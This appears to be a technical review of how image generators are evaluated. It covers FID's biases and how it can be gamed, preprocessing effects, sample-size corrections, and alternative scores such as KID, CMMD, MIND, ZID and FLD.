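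In a stress test, the researchers trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with adjustments 100 times larger than usual. The pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception Score was 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs. An evaluator who looked only at these two scores would have chosen the damaged generator over the original.

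A model with a worse FID can also produce objects with better structure. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on features from SigLIP2, a network that learned to match pictures with text, its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71. Yet the objects in its pictures had better structure than those from the version with an FID of 0.81.

### Averaging over six extractors

Yang and colleagues propose a score called FDr⁶ that uses six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Raw distances from different extractors are on different scales. The validation photographs, for example, are at an FD of 56.87 from the training photographs in ConvNeXt features and 0.04 in MAE features. So for each extractor they calculate a ratio,

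FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

and FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios. Real validation photographs score exactly 1 by definition. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set. The FD is a squared distance, though, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a distance about 1.4 times as large, and nothing in the definition ties it to human perception.

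The table gives the ratios for pMF-H before FD-loss, after training on Inception features alone, and after training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together.

| Extractor | Before | Trained on Inception | Trained on three extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 5.43 | 3.58 | 1.74 |
| MAE | 6.25 | 3.42 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP2 | 15.33 | 10.81 | 2.46 |
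| CLIP | 11.68 | 10.27 | 5.77 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| FID | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The generator with the record FID of 0.72 has a ratio well below 1 on Inception features but above 10 on both SigLIP2 and CLIP features. The version trained on three extractors has a slightly worse FID but a much better average. Its FDr⁶ of 1.89 is the best that Yang and colleagues obtained for 256×256 images.

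Averaging across extractors can also show when a generator has improved on one extractor but worsened on the others. After JiT-H, originally a multi-step generator, was trained with FD-loss on Inception features, its FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, the same as pMF-H's, but its FDr⁶ worsened from 7.66 to 10.18, a decline that FID alone would not have shown.

A generator can still be optimized for the average in the same way. The average of 1.89 includes three extractors used as training targets, and the generator scores better than real photographs on two of them. The ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, is 5.77. Yang and colleagues ran their human preference study partly because they worried that they had only found a broader score that a generator could exploit. They say FDr⁶ should not replace human evaluation.

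An average can also hide a fault that only one extractor detects. If the fault raises one ratio from 1 to 4 and leaves the other five at 1, FDr⁶ rises only to 1.5. Reporting all six ratios, as Yang and colleagues also do, avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal faults that all six extractors miss, and Yang and colleagues believe their own pictures contain such faults. Joining the six lists of features into one doesn't remove this limit, because the data-processing inequality still applies to the combined list.

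A wider set of extractors may help somewhat with measuring harm. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from captions, which often mention that a picture shows a child, so they may keep more information about age than Inception does. But each ratio depends only on the mean and covariance of the features, so it can lose a distinction that the extractor keeps. None of the six ratios estimates how many images show children or how many are harmful.

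### Small details in medical images

Medical images are a useful test because a small detail can matter more than the rest of the image. Hospitals and researchers want synthetic scans partly because privacy rules and the cost of expert labelling make real ones scarce. A diagnostic program trained on synthetic scans with misshapen tumours may misdiagnose patients.

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) examined this on two collections of brain scans, one showing tumours and the other blood vessels. They altered real scans in controlled ways, by adding noise, shifting the whole collection and changing the shape of small structures, and recorded which scores responded. Nearly all the scores they tested, including FID, were insensitive to local changes such as a distorted tumour boundary, which might matter more to a radiologist than almost anything else in the scan.

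Deo and colleagues also compared three types of generator, including a GAN and a diffusion model, by passing the generated scans to a network that outlines structures. The ranking of the generators by score repeatedly differed from their ranking on this task. They acknowledge that the task results are uncertain too, because a generated scan has no true outline to check against.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, avoided this problem by testing on real images. They asked whether a similarity score predicts how useful synthetic eye images are for training. Their larger dataset had about 101,000 photographs of the retina, but its training set included only 2,616 eyes with signs of glaucoma that called for referral, compared with 78,537 without. They generated 75,921 synthetic glaucoma images to balance the two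 groups, trained classifiers on the mixture and tested them on real photographs. A second experiment used synthetic cross-sections of the retina to train networks that outline its layers.

Wu and colleagues compared 24 versions of three generators in all, using seven scores. Some scores used Inception features, others used CLIP or DINOv2, and one used RETFound, a network trained specifically on retinal images. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. τ was above 0.5 for all but one of the 63 pairs of scores (21 per generator), and above 0.7 for 78 per cent of the pairs. They found that the scores largely agreed with each other but did not match the results of the classifiers and outlining networks.

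Agreement between extractors is therefore weak evidence that a score measures the right thing, and even the specialist extractor mostly gave the same ranking. However, the second experiment had only 50 real test images, which makes FID unstable. Usefulness for training also isn't the same as anatomical accuracy, because accurate images could add little to a classifier that had already seen similar ones.

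Scores varied more between extractors in *HistoFID*, where Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared Inception with five networks trained on microscope images of tissue. They split one collection of breast tissue images into two halves of 25,000 and measured the FD between them, which ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the extractor. Both halves came from the same source, so these values reflect sampling error and the scale of each network's features.

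To make the extractors comparable, Bhat and colleagues divided each later distance by the distance between the halves. Even then, the ranking of generators could depend on the extractor. Inception gave the generators PixCell and CytoSyn ratios of 1.96 and 2.14, where lower is better. The other five extractors all ranked CytoSyn first, in one case with a ratio of 1.42 against 2.52 for PixCell. The comparison wasn't quite even, because PixCell received guidance from existing tissue features and CytoSyn did not.

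Bhat and colleagues also tested whether the FD reflects how tissue types are arranged across slides. Software cuts large pathology slides into small tiles before extracting features. The test compared two collections built from the same mix of tiles. Each slide contained a single tissue type in the first collection and equal parts of two types in the second. The FD between the collections was 0.026 when computed on tiles, but 8.36 when a network called CHIEF condensed each whole slide into one list of features. A second slide-level network showed no such increase, so using whole-slide features does not guarantee that the FD will detect a difference in arrangement.

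Bhat and colleagues also found evidence in favour of these distances. Two pathologists, who didn't know how the images had been altered, ranked versions of tissue images by their similarity to an original. Their rankings agreed closely with those from the feature distances, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for Inception and 0.96 for two of the specialist networks. Several of the researchers work for the company whose image compression software the study also evaluates, so an independent repetition would be useful. The result is consistent with the findings on brain scans, because the tissue images were altered by changes in staining, loss of focus and compression, which affect the whole image, while Deo and colleagues changed only the outline of a tumour.

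## How preprocessing and sample size change the score

Two laboratories can get different FIDs from the same generator and feature extractor if they prepare the images differently. Before an image reaches Inception, software rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, saves it to a file, reloads it and resizes it to 299 by 299 pixels. The reference photographs go through similar steps, often in another laboratory and with other software. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how much these steps change the score.

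### Resizing

If software shrinks a picture by keeping only every fourth pixel, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged patterns that aren't in the original, an error known as aliasing. To avoid this, software can blur the picture first, using a wider blur the more the picture shrinks. PIL, a common Python image library, does this, but two popular FID programs, written for the neural-network frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, used a blur of fixed width.

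Parmar and colleagues used five routines to shrink portraits from 1,024 pixels on a side to 299. In the first column of scores below, both sets contain the same real photographs, so the whole score comes from resizing. The other two columns give scores for faces generated by StyleGAN2. In the second column, PIL's bicubic routine shrank the reference photographs, whichever routine shrank the faces. In the third, the same routine shrank both sets.

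| Resizing routine | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, reference always PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2, same routine for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

A resizing mismatch arises easily when one group shares a file of reference statistics and another resizes its generated images with a different library. StyleGAN2's FID on a set of portraits then rises from 2.98 to 7.45 with no change to the generator. Recent methods typically differed by less than 1 on the same portraits, according to Parmar and colleagues.

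When the real and generated images go through the same resizing routine, aliasing slightly improves the score. The effect was larger on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, where FID fell from 65.32 with PIL bicubic to 57.45 with TensorFlow's routine. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that proper resizing makes FID more sensitive to actual differences between the two sets.

Resizing can also change what a generator learns. Researchers often shrink training images to save computing time, so Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on portraits that different routines had shrunk to 256 pixels. The average FID over three training runs was 6.21 with PIL bicubic and 4.82 with the nearest-pixel method. The generators trained on the nearest-pixel portraits scored better, even though those portraits were visibly damaged. Parmar and colleagues suspect that properly resized portraits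 are harder to imitate because they keep more detail.

In other tests, switching between aliased and anti-aliased resizing changed which method, or which stage of a single training run, had the lowest FID, and therefore which model a researcher selecting by FID would have kept.

### Compression and rounding

JPEG compression discards detail that people rarely notice. Parmar and colleagues compared real 256-pixel portraits with JPEG copies saved at PIL's default quality setting of 75. The copies looked the same as the originals but had an FID of about 21 against them, worse than the score of about 3 for StyleGAN2's generated faces. Compression changed the score less for larger pictures, because shrinking them to 299 pixels removes some of the damage.

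Compression can also improve FID. A StyleGAN2 trained on church photographs that were available only as JPEGs of quality 75 had not fully learned to imitate the compression marks. Its images scored 4.00 when saved without loss and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs of quality 87. Comparisons of a model's FID before and after adding a safety filter should therefore use the same file format for both sets of images, because a change of format may outweigh the filter's effect.

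Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, by contrast, changed FID by less than 0.01.

### Evaluators and copies of Inception

Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a program that resizes images with an anti-aliased bicubic routine and comes with reference statistics for common datasets. They also advised researchers to store training images in the lossless PNG format.

Several recent ImageNet papers get consistency another way, by reusing the evaluation software and reference files of ADM, a diffusion model from 2021. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) and *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) both do this. It removes the mismatch between laboratories as long as they all prepare their images the same way. The software enlarges 256-pixel images, a common ImageNet size, to 299 pixels, so aliasing can only enter earlier, when someone shrinks the original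 photographs. At 512 pixels, the software has to shrink the images again, which can also introduce aliasing.

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* uses a different program, torch-fidelity, which contains a PyTorch version of Inception-v3. The researchers took some of their reference statistics from files published by three earlier projects. Nobody had released the rest, so they computed those from training images.

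A port of Inception to another framework has to reproduce the trained weights, scale pixel values in the same way, and treat the edges of an image the same way when it averages features. Otherwise, the same image gets different features, and a reference file made with one port can't be reliably compared with images processed by another. The near-identical TensorFlow and PyTorch scores in the table don't show how much this matters, because that test varied only the resizing.

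### Why small samples raise the score

Suppose a single feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both the reference set and the generator's full distribution. The covariance term is then (1 − 1)² = 0. A finite sample of generated images might have a standard deviation of 0.97 or 1.02, which would make the term 0.0009 or 0.0004. An error in either direction raises the score, so the errors don't cancel on average. The same is true of the mean term.

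Small errors in the estimated mean and covariance add up across 2,048 features. If the features were independent with a variance of 1, and the evaluator knew the reference's mean and covariance exactly, a perfect generator would still score about 21 with 50,000 images. Errors in the means would contribute only 0.04 points, and errors in the covariance matrix would contribute the rest. Inception features are correlated and differ in scale, so the actual bias differs, but it arises in the same way.

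Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, describe how the bias shrinks as the number of images N grows:

average FID with N images = FID with unlimited images + K/N + smaller terms

Chen's scores for one set of real CIFAR-10 images against another were 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. The true distance is 0, so these scores are entirely error. They closely fit the rule that the error is inversely proportional to sample size. By that rule, using 12.5 times as many images should cut 24.3 to 1.94.

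An FID score computed from N images is too high by about K/N on average. K depends on how the generator's features vary, so it differs between models, and two models can be ranked wrongly even when both are scored on the same number of images. Suppose model A has a true FID of 2.0 and a K of 40,000, while model B has a true FID of 2.2 and a K of 20,000. With 50,000 images each, A scores 2.8 and B scores 2.6 on average, so the worse model gets the better score. With 500,000 images each, the average scores are 2.08 and 2.24, which is the right order.

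Chong and Forsyth separately trained two GANs of identical design and found that their ranking changed with sample size. One led at one sample size, the two tied at another, and the order reversed at a third. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) had already constructed pairs of distributions that FID usually ranks wrongly at realistic sample sizes. It also proved that no finite-sample estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution.

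### Correcting the bias

Extrapolating to an infinite sample can remove most of the bias in FID. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/N, where N is the sample size, and take the line's value where 1/N is zero. A line through Chen's two CIFAR-10 baseline scores, 24.3 and 1.99, gives about 0.05 at that point, close to the true value of 0. Chong and Forsyth tested the method by predicting the FID at 100,000 images from pools of 50,000, and the predictions were accurate for all the GANs they tried.

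Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how many images such corrections need. (The first-named author is not the Chen of the CIFAR-10 baselines.) Their proofs assume that the features are exactly Gaussian, that the evaluator knows the reference's mean and covariance exactly, and that the means and covariances stay within fixed bounds. With d features and n generated images, and leaving out constant factors, the worst-case errors are:

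- ordinary FID: √(d/n) + d²/n
- straight-line extrapolation: √(d/n) + d³/n²
- their new method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD): √(d/n).

The √(d/n) part is random scatter, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. The second part, where there is one, is bias. To keep the same accuracy as d grows, the number of images must therefore grow in proportion to d² for ordinary FID, d^1.5 for extrapolation and d for RTD. With 2,048 features, d², d^1.5 and d are about 4.2 million, 93,000 and 2,048. These aren't recommended sample sizes, because they leave out the constants, but they show how differently the methods scale.

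Squaring a sample average gives a result that is too high on average, because its error is multiplied by itself. Multiplying the averages of two separate samples avoids this bias, because their errors are independent. RTD therefore uses part of the images for a first estimate of the covariance matrix, writes the remaining error as a series of products, and estimates the factors of each product from separate batches.

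Real Inception features aren't Gaussian, so Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators. The true FIDs are unknown, so they used RTD estimates from 300,000 images per generator as substitutes. The table gives the average error against these estimates. VALE, their refinement of extrapolation, fits a curve instead of a line and gives more weight to the more reliable points.

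| Method | Error with 10,000 images | Error with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE with a second-order curve | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.59 | 0.08 |

VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as straight-line extrapolation with 50,000, so it needed only a fifth as many generated images. RTD was the most accurate method at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000, because its first estimate of the covariance matrix was too poor. The correct value was defined using RTD, which might have favoured that method, but RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 when the correct value was instead taken from extrapolation or from ordinary FID on the 300,000 images. Each calculation took two seconds or less, so computing time is no reason to avoid a correction.

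In these measurements, the error of ordinary FID at 50,000 images was similar for all seven generators, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 around the average of 0.63. Most of the bias would cancel in a comparison between two of them, and only models with very close scores could be ranked in the wrong order. Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare uncorrected FIDs, even at equal sample sizes, therefore matters mainly for close scores when the sample sizes are equal. Comparing a score from 10,000 images with one from 50,000 is much worse, since the bias alone differs by about 3.

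Very low FIDs are harder to interpret as absolute values than as a ranking of models. One version of the diffusion model EDM2-S has a published FID of 0.97 but an RTD estimate of 0.33, so about two thirds of the published figure may be sampling bias. If the bias is similar for the generator that Yang and colleagues trained to an FID of 0.72, it accounts for most of that score. For StyleGAN-XL at 64 pixels, the published FID of 1.51 is lower than the RTD estimate of 1.94. Sampling bias would make the published figure higher, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way.

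### Variation between runs

Averaging several runs reduces random scatter but not bias, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. A narrow error bar therefore doesn't mean that a score is close to the true value.

Chong and Forsyth generated 50 sets of 50,000 images from each of five trained GANs. The average FIDs ranged from 4.33 to 14.61, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. The bias of about 0.63 in the newer ImageNet generators is at least ten times as large as these standard deviations.

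Retraining the model adds another source of variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured both sources for SiT, an image generator, on ImageNet, using 20 to 25 training seeds and ten sampling seeds (numbers that start a computer's sequence of random choices). It found variation of about 1.3 per cent of the score. For two models with FIDs near 2, the standard deviation would be about 0.026 for each score and 0.037 for the difference between them, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the 1.3 per cent applies to this generator and training method and may not carry over to others. In the resizing experiment by Parmar and colleagues, the spread between three StyleGAN2 training runs was larger, at 2 to 4 per cent of the average.

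The score also depends on which run a paper reports. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 0.04 for Chong and Forsyth's GANs. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) instead averages FID over three sets of seeds and reports the standard deviation. But its CIFAR-10 experiments use the stage of training with the best average, and picking the best of many stages somewhat favours lucky measurements.

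### Reference photographs and guidance

*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* compares its images with ImageNet's full training set, while *Ambient Dataloops* compares its text-to-image results with COCO's validation photographs. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training photographs. By the triangle inequality, switching between these two reference sets can change the square root of a generator's FID by at most √1.68, or about 1.3. A generator that scores 2.29 against the training photographs could therefore score anything from 0.05 to 7.9 against the validation photographs. These are outer limits, but they show that one score can't be converted into the other without recalculating it.

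The score also depends on the quality of the reference images. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, *Ambient Dataloops* trains generators partly on deliberately corrupted images but always uses the clean images as the reference. A corrupted reference set would have favored a generator that reproduced the corruption.

Guidance changes the score without any retraining. Chen raised the guidance setting of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, and found that its images went from too varied to too alike. Suppose this lowers one feature's standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.0 and then to 0.7, while the reference images have a standard deviation of 1.0. The covariance term in FID falls from 0.04 to 0, then rises to 0.09. A researcher who tries ten settings and reports the best will therefore tend to get a lower FID than one who uses the default with the same model.

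### What a report must state

*No Channels Left Behind* (2026) gives most of the necessary details. It reports using 50,000 generated images, ADM's evaluator, the ImageNet reference statistics, a guidance setting of 1.5 and a sampling seed of 42. It also names the version of the model's weights, the network that turns the model's output into pixels, and the sampling method with its error tolerances. Reporting the seed lets others repeat the measurement, but a single seed doesn't show how much the score varies between seeds. Two of the paper's other experiments follow different protocols, so even FIDs from the same paper aren't always comparable.

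Before comparing two FIDs, a reader needs to know the following about each:

- **Generated images:** how many there were, and which categories or captions the researchers used
- **Model settings:** the guidance, the sampling method and number of steps, and how the researchers chose the version of the model
- **Reference set:** the collection, the training or validation part of it, the number and size of the images, and the source of the statistics file
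- **Image handling:** the resizing routine for each set, and the file format with any compression setting
- **Software:** the evaluation program, its version and its port of Inception
- **Bias correction:** whether the score is ordinary FID or a corrected estimate, and by which method
- **Variation:** the number of sampling seeds and training runs, and whether the figure is an average or the best result.

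If any of this is missing for either score, the safest course is to generate new images from both models and evaluate them with the same program.

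## Other similarity scores and the problem of copied data

Most proposed replacements for FID still turn each image into a list of features, but change how they compare the features of real and generated images. Some also change the feature extractor. Each fixes particular faults of FID, but nearly all give a perfect result to a model that only copies its training data.

### KID and CMMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance based on similarities between pairs of items. A function called a kernel, written k(x, y), says how similar two lists of features are. If x and x′ are two independent draws from the real features, and y and y′ are two from the generated features, then

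MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over such draws. The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the two distributions are equal, pairs from different sets are as similar on average as pairs from the same set, so the result is zero.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. With this kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are equal, so it can distinguish the fair coin with values ±1 from the standard Gaussian, which FID's formula could not. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within the coin's values, 0.577 within the Gaussian's and 0.551 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.044.

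The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), introduced in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, is the MMD² of Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree three. An evaluator estimates it by averaging the kernel over pairs of different images. This estimate is correct on average at any sample size, so KID doesn't have FID's bias. The estimate can be slightly negative.

KID still has two of FID's weaknesses. It uses Inception, and its kernel compares only the averages of features and of products of up to three features, including squares and cubes. These averages are the same for the coin and the Gaussian, so their KID is zero. Chen also computed KID for the 512 noise images that an optimizer had fitted to ImageNet's mean and covariance. KID was −0.000052 for the noise and 0.0000086 for held-out photographs, so it did not reveal which set was noise.

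Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the extractor and the kernel. Their score, CMMD, is the MMD² of CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 10, multiplied by 1,000 to make the numbers readable. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and Inception on about a million images. To test the formula separately from the extractor, they compared a round Gaussian distribution with a mixture of four Gaussians. They moved the four further apart in stages while keeping the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance was 0 at every stage, while the MMD rose from 0 to 244.9.

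They then asked people to compare two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps. One version ran all its steps and the other stopped early, which made its pictures worse. Three raters judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts, and a version won a comparison if at least two raters preferred it. Lower is better for every score in the table.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
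|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to infinite samples | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Only CMMD agreed with the raters. Sample-size bias can't explain FID's error, because extrapolated FID and KID made the same one. The test doesn't show whether CMMD succeeded because of CLIP or because of the kernel. CLIP is the likelier reason, since in the earlier study of 41 generators an MMD-type distance and the Fréchet distance ranked models almost identically on the same features. The comparison involved only one generator and a version of it that the researchers had deliberately weakened, though FID gave a better score to every early-stopped version they tried. These results are good evidence that FID can mislead, but weaker evidence that CMMD agrees with people in general.

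In another test, the researchers converted Muse's pictures into grids of codes, replaced each code with a random one 20 per cent of the time, and turned the codes back into pictures. The damage was plainly visible, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. CMMD improved with each of Muse's refinement steps, while FID got worse.

CMMD also needs fewer images than FID. For a Stable Diffusion model, FID stabilized only above 20,000 images, whereas CMMD gave consistent values with far smaller sets.

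CMMD compares images using CLIP embeddings, so it misses differences that CLIP doesn't capture. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP was trained mainly on natural images and may work poorly on medical scans. The paper proposes separate measures of fidelity, memorization and coverage for generated radiology images.

Using a different distance also does not remove the influence of the reference set. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found on six datasets that FID can worsen as samples improve when the reference images are widely dispersed. Tests with other feature extractors and distances supported this conclusion.

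### Precision, recall, density and coverage

FID, KID and CMMD each combine fidelity and diversity in one number, whereas precision and recall measure them separately. In the usual version, the evaluator draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour, with k often set to 3 or 5. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

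Reporting precision and recall separately can reveal a trade-off that a single score hides. At the lowest guidance setting in Chen's test of DiT-XL/2, precision was between 0.4 and 0.65 and average recall was 0.75, so the pictures were varied but often unlike real ones. At the highest setting, precision reached 0.89 but recall fell to 0.025, so someone who looked only at precision would have chosen a generator that had lost nearly all its variety.

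A single unusual real image can distort precision. Its nearest neighbours are far away, so its ball is huge, and poor generated images may fall inside it. Naeem and colleagues proposed density and coverage to reduce such effects. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, then divides the average count by k, so one oversized ball adds little. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Recall uses balls around generated images instead, so a few strange outputs could inflate it.

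Density still rises when a generator concentrates its outputs where the real data is densest. In Chen's test with a restricted face generator, density measured against the unrestricted output rose from 0.96 to 1.94 as recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. An evaluator therefore has to read density alongside coverage or recall. All four measures also depend on the extractor and on k, and none measures what kind of image lies inside a ball.

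### MIND

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, return to the idea of moving one distribution onto another but drop FID's Gaussian formula. Their Monge Inception Distance reduces a problem in 2,048 dimensions to many problems in one dimension:

1. Pick a random direction in feature space and record how far along it each image lies.
2. Sort the values for the real images and, separately, those for an equal number of generated images.
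3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, and average the squared gaps.
4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, take the average, and multiply it by three times the number of features.

Sorting gives the exact minimum for each direction, whatever the shape of the distributions. The multiplication only brings the values close to FID's. For the coin and the Gaussian, which have one feature, the average squared gap is about 0.40, so MIND is about 1.2, while FID's formula gives 0.

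MIND's main advantage is that it needs fewer images and less computing time than FID. On ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, it reliably separated generated images from real ones with 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. Calculating MIND at that set size took less than a hundredth of the time FID took. In another test, Berthet and colleagues mixed celebrity portraits into ImageNet pictures, at shares from 1 to 10 per cent. With at least 5,000 images, MIND was as good as MMD at ranking the mixtures correctly, and better than FID.

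They also attacked the scores by imperceptibly altering the pixels of 4,096 copies of a single picture, so that the set's mean and covariance moved towards those of the reference images. To a viewer, the set still had no variety. FID fell to 11.2 per cent of its original value, MMD to 12.2 per cent and MIND to 31.1 per cent. In theory, MIND can be zero only when the two distributions are equal, but the alterations still lowered it by more than two thirds.

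Small samples raise MIND as they raise FID, because two finite sets of real images never pair up perfectly. In Chen's tests with 200 items per set, MIND detected a 5 per cent shrinkage of real CIFAR-10 features in 18 per cent of trials, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Berthet and colleagues recommend 5,000 images, so this result doesn't apply to normal use. They describe MIND as a purely statistical measure that doesn't assess qualities such as beauty or the legibility of text in a picture.

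### ZID

None of the distances above has a built-in way to tell whether a gap could be due to chance, and none shows whether spread has increased or decreased. Chen designed ZID to do both.

ZID pools the real and generated features and measures the similarity of every pair. With equal numbers of real and generated items, let U_r be the total similarity among the real items and U_g the total among the generated ones. Subtracting the value expected by chance from a weighted sum of the two gives a quantity proportional to the MMD. The sign of U_r − U_g indicates whether the generated images have too little spread (negative, because U_g is large) or too much (positive).

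Chen measures similarity by rank among nearest neighbours, with a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width, and with a much narrower Gaussian kernel that picks up unusually close pairs. Each measure gives a sum and a difference, for six numbers in total. Chen scales each number by how much it would vary by chance, then combines them so that one large number is enough to raise the score.

The permutation test works by shuffling. If the real and generated features came from the same distribution, the labels "real" and "generated" would be arbitrary. The evaluator reassigns them at random, say 499 times, recalculates ZID each time, and computes

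p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the original) / 500

A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a score this large. Chen checked the test by comparing two sets of real images 500 times. At the 5 per cent level, the test gave a false positive in 4.8 per cent of the comparisons, close to the expected rate.

The next table adds KID and ZID to Chen's test of FID on eight alterations of CIFAR-10 features. It shows how often each score was worse for the severe version of an alteration than for the mild one.

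| Change to the features | KID, out of 100 | ZID, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the average | 100 | 99 |
| Linear dependence between features | 100 | 100 |
| Points unlike any real data | 100 | 100 |
| Loss of diversity | 64 | 100 |
| Nonlinear dependence | 61 | 92 |
| Skewness | 61 | 100 |
| Different tails | 48 | 100 |
| Separate clusters | 59 | 83 |

ZID's sign also worked on real generators. FID, KID and ZID all had their best average values for DiT-XL/2 at the same guidance setting and got worse on either side of it. Only ZID's sign distinguished too much variety from too little, and it did so for all six ImageNet categories in the test. ZID also gave the optimized noise images a score of 17.2, against 0.86 for real photographs.

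ZID does not always give a clear direction. For the noise images, the ordinary kernel indicated too little spread and the narrow one too much, so the ZID result was a conflict. The same happened with a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at 15 and 25 denoising steps. ZID is also not always the most sensitive score. When Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten categories, FID detected the change in 93 per cent of trials and ZID in 85 per cent. Chen designed ZID, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

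With enough images, a test will give a small p-value for any difference the features retain, including a harmless one such as slightly brighter skies. A large p-value doesn't show that two distributions are equal, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. A ZID score tends to grow with the sample size, so two scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same number of images, as well as the same extractor and reference.

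### Video, sound, text and molecules

Three versions of FID for other kinds of data use different extractors but still compare only means and covariances. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) commonly uses I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions in short clips. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), developed to evaluate software that cleans up music recordings, originally used VGGish, an audio classifier. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) compares generated molecules with real ones using a network trained to predict their biological activity.

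MAUVE, a score for generated text, uses a language model to extract features of human and machine-written passages, sorts all the passages into clusters, and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. The score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. It falls when a model writes kinds of passages that people rarely write, or fails to write kinds that people often write. But because MAUVE compares only these shares, replacing a passage that gives correct medical advice with one that gives a dangerous dose doesn't change the score if both fall in the same cluster.

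FVD is known to measure motion poorly. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024), Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues distorted videos so that the motion became unnatural while single frames kept about the same quality, and FVD rose only slightly. They also lowered FVD considerably, without improving the motion, by selecting videos from a large generated pool. They traced the problem largely to the extractor, which was trained to recognize human actions, many of which are recognizable from a single frame. Features from networks trained on video without labels were more sensitive to motion.

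### A model that only copies

Suppose a model has stored its training images and outputs each of them once. If the training set is also the reference set, the model's FID and MIND are exactly 0, its precision, recall and coverage are 1, and its KID and CMMD are 0 apart from sampling error. Yet the model has produced nothing new, and it reveals every private or copyrighted image it was trained on.

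Using separate test images as the reference doesn't solve the problem. The training and test photographs usually come from the same source, so a copy of the training set resembles the test set about as closely as a perfect generator's output would. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's training and validation photographs, which is the score the copying model would get against the validation set. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features and found that the copying model beat the best generators of the time.

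Their own score, Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), rewards novelty as well as fidelity and diversity. It needs three sets of images: generated images, the model's training images, and test images that the model has never seen. The calculation has four steps:

1. Extract the features of all the images.
2. Place a bell curve on each generated image's features. The average of these curves estimates how likely the model is to produce an image with any given features.
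3. Adjust the width of each curve separately so that the training images become as likely as possible under this average.
4. Measure how likely the test images are under the result.

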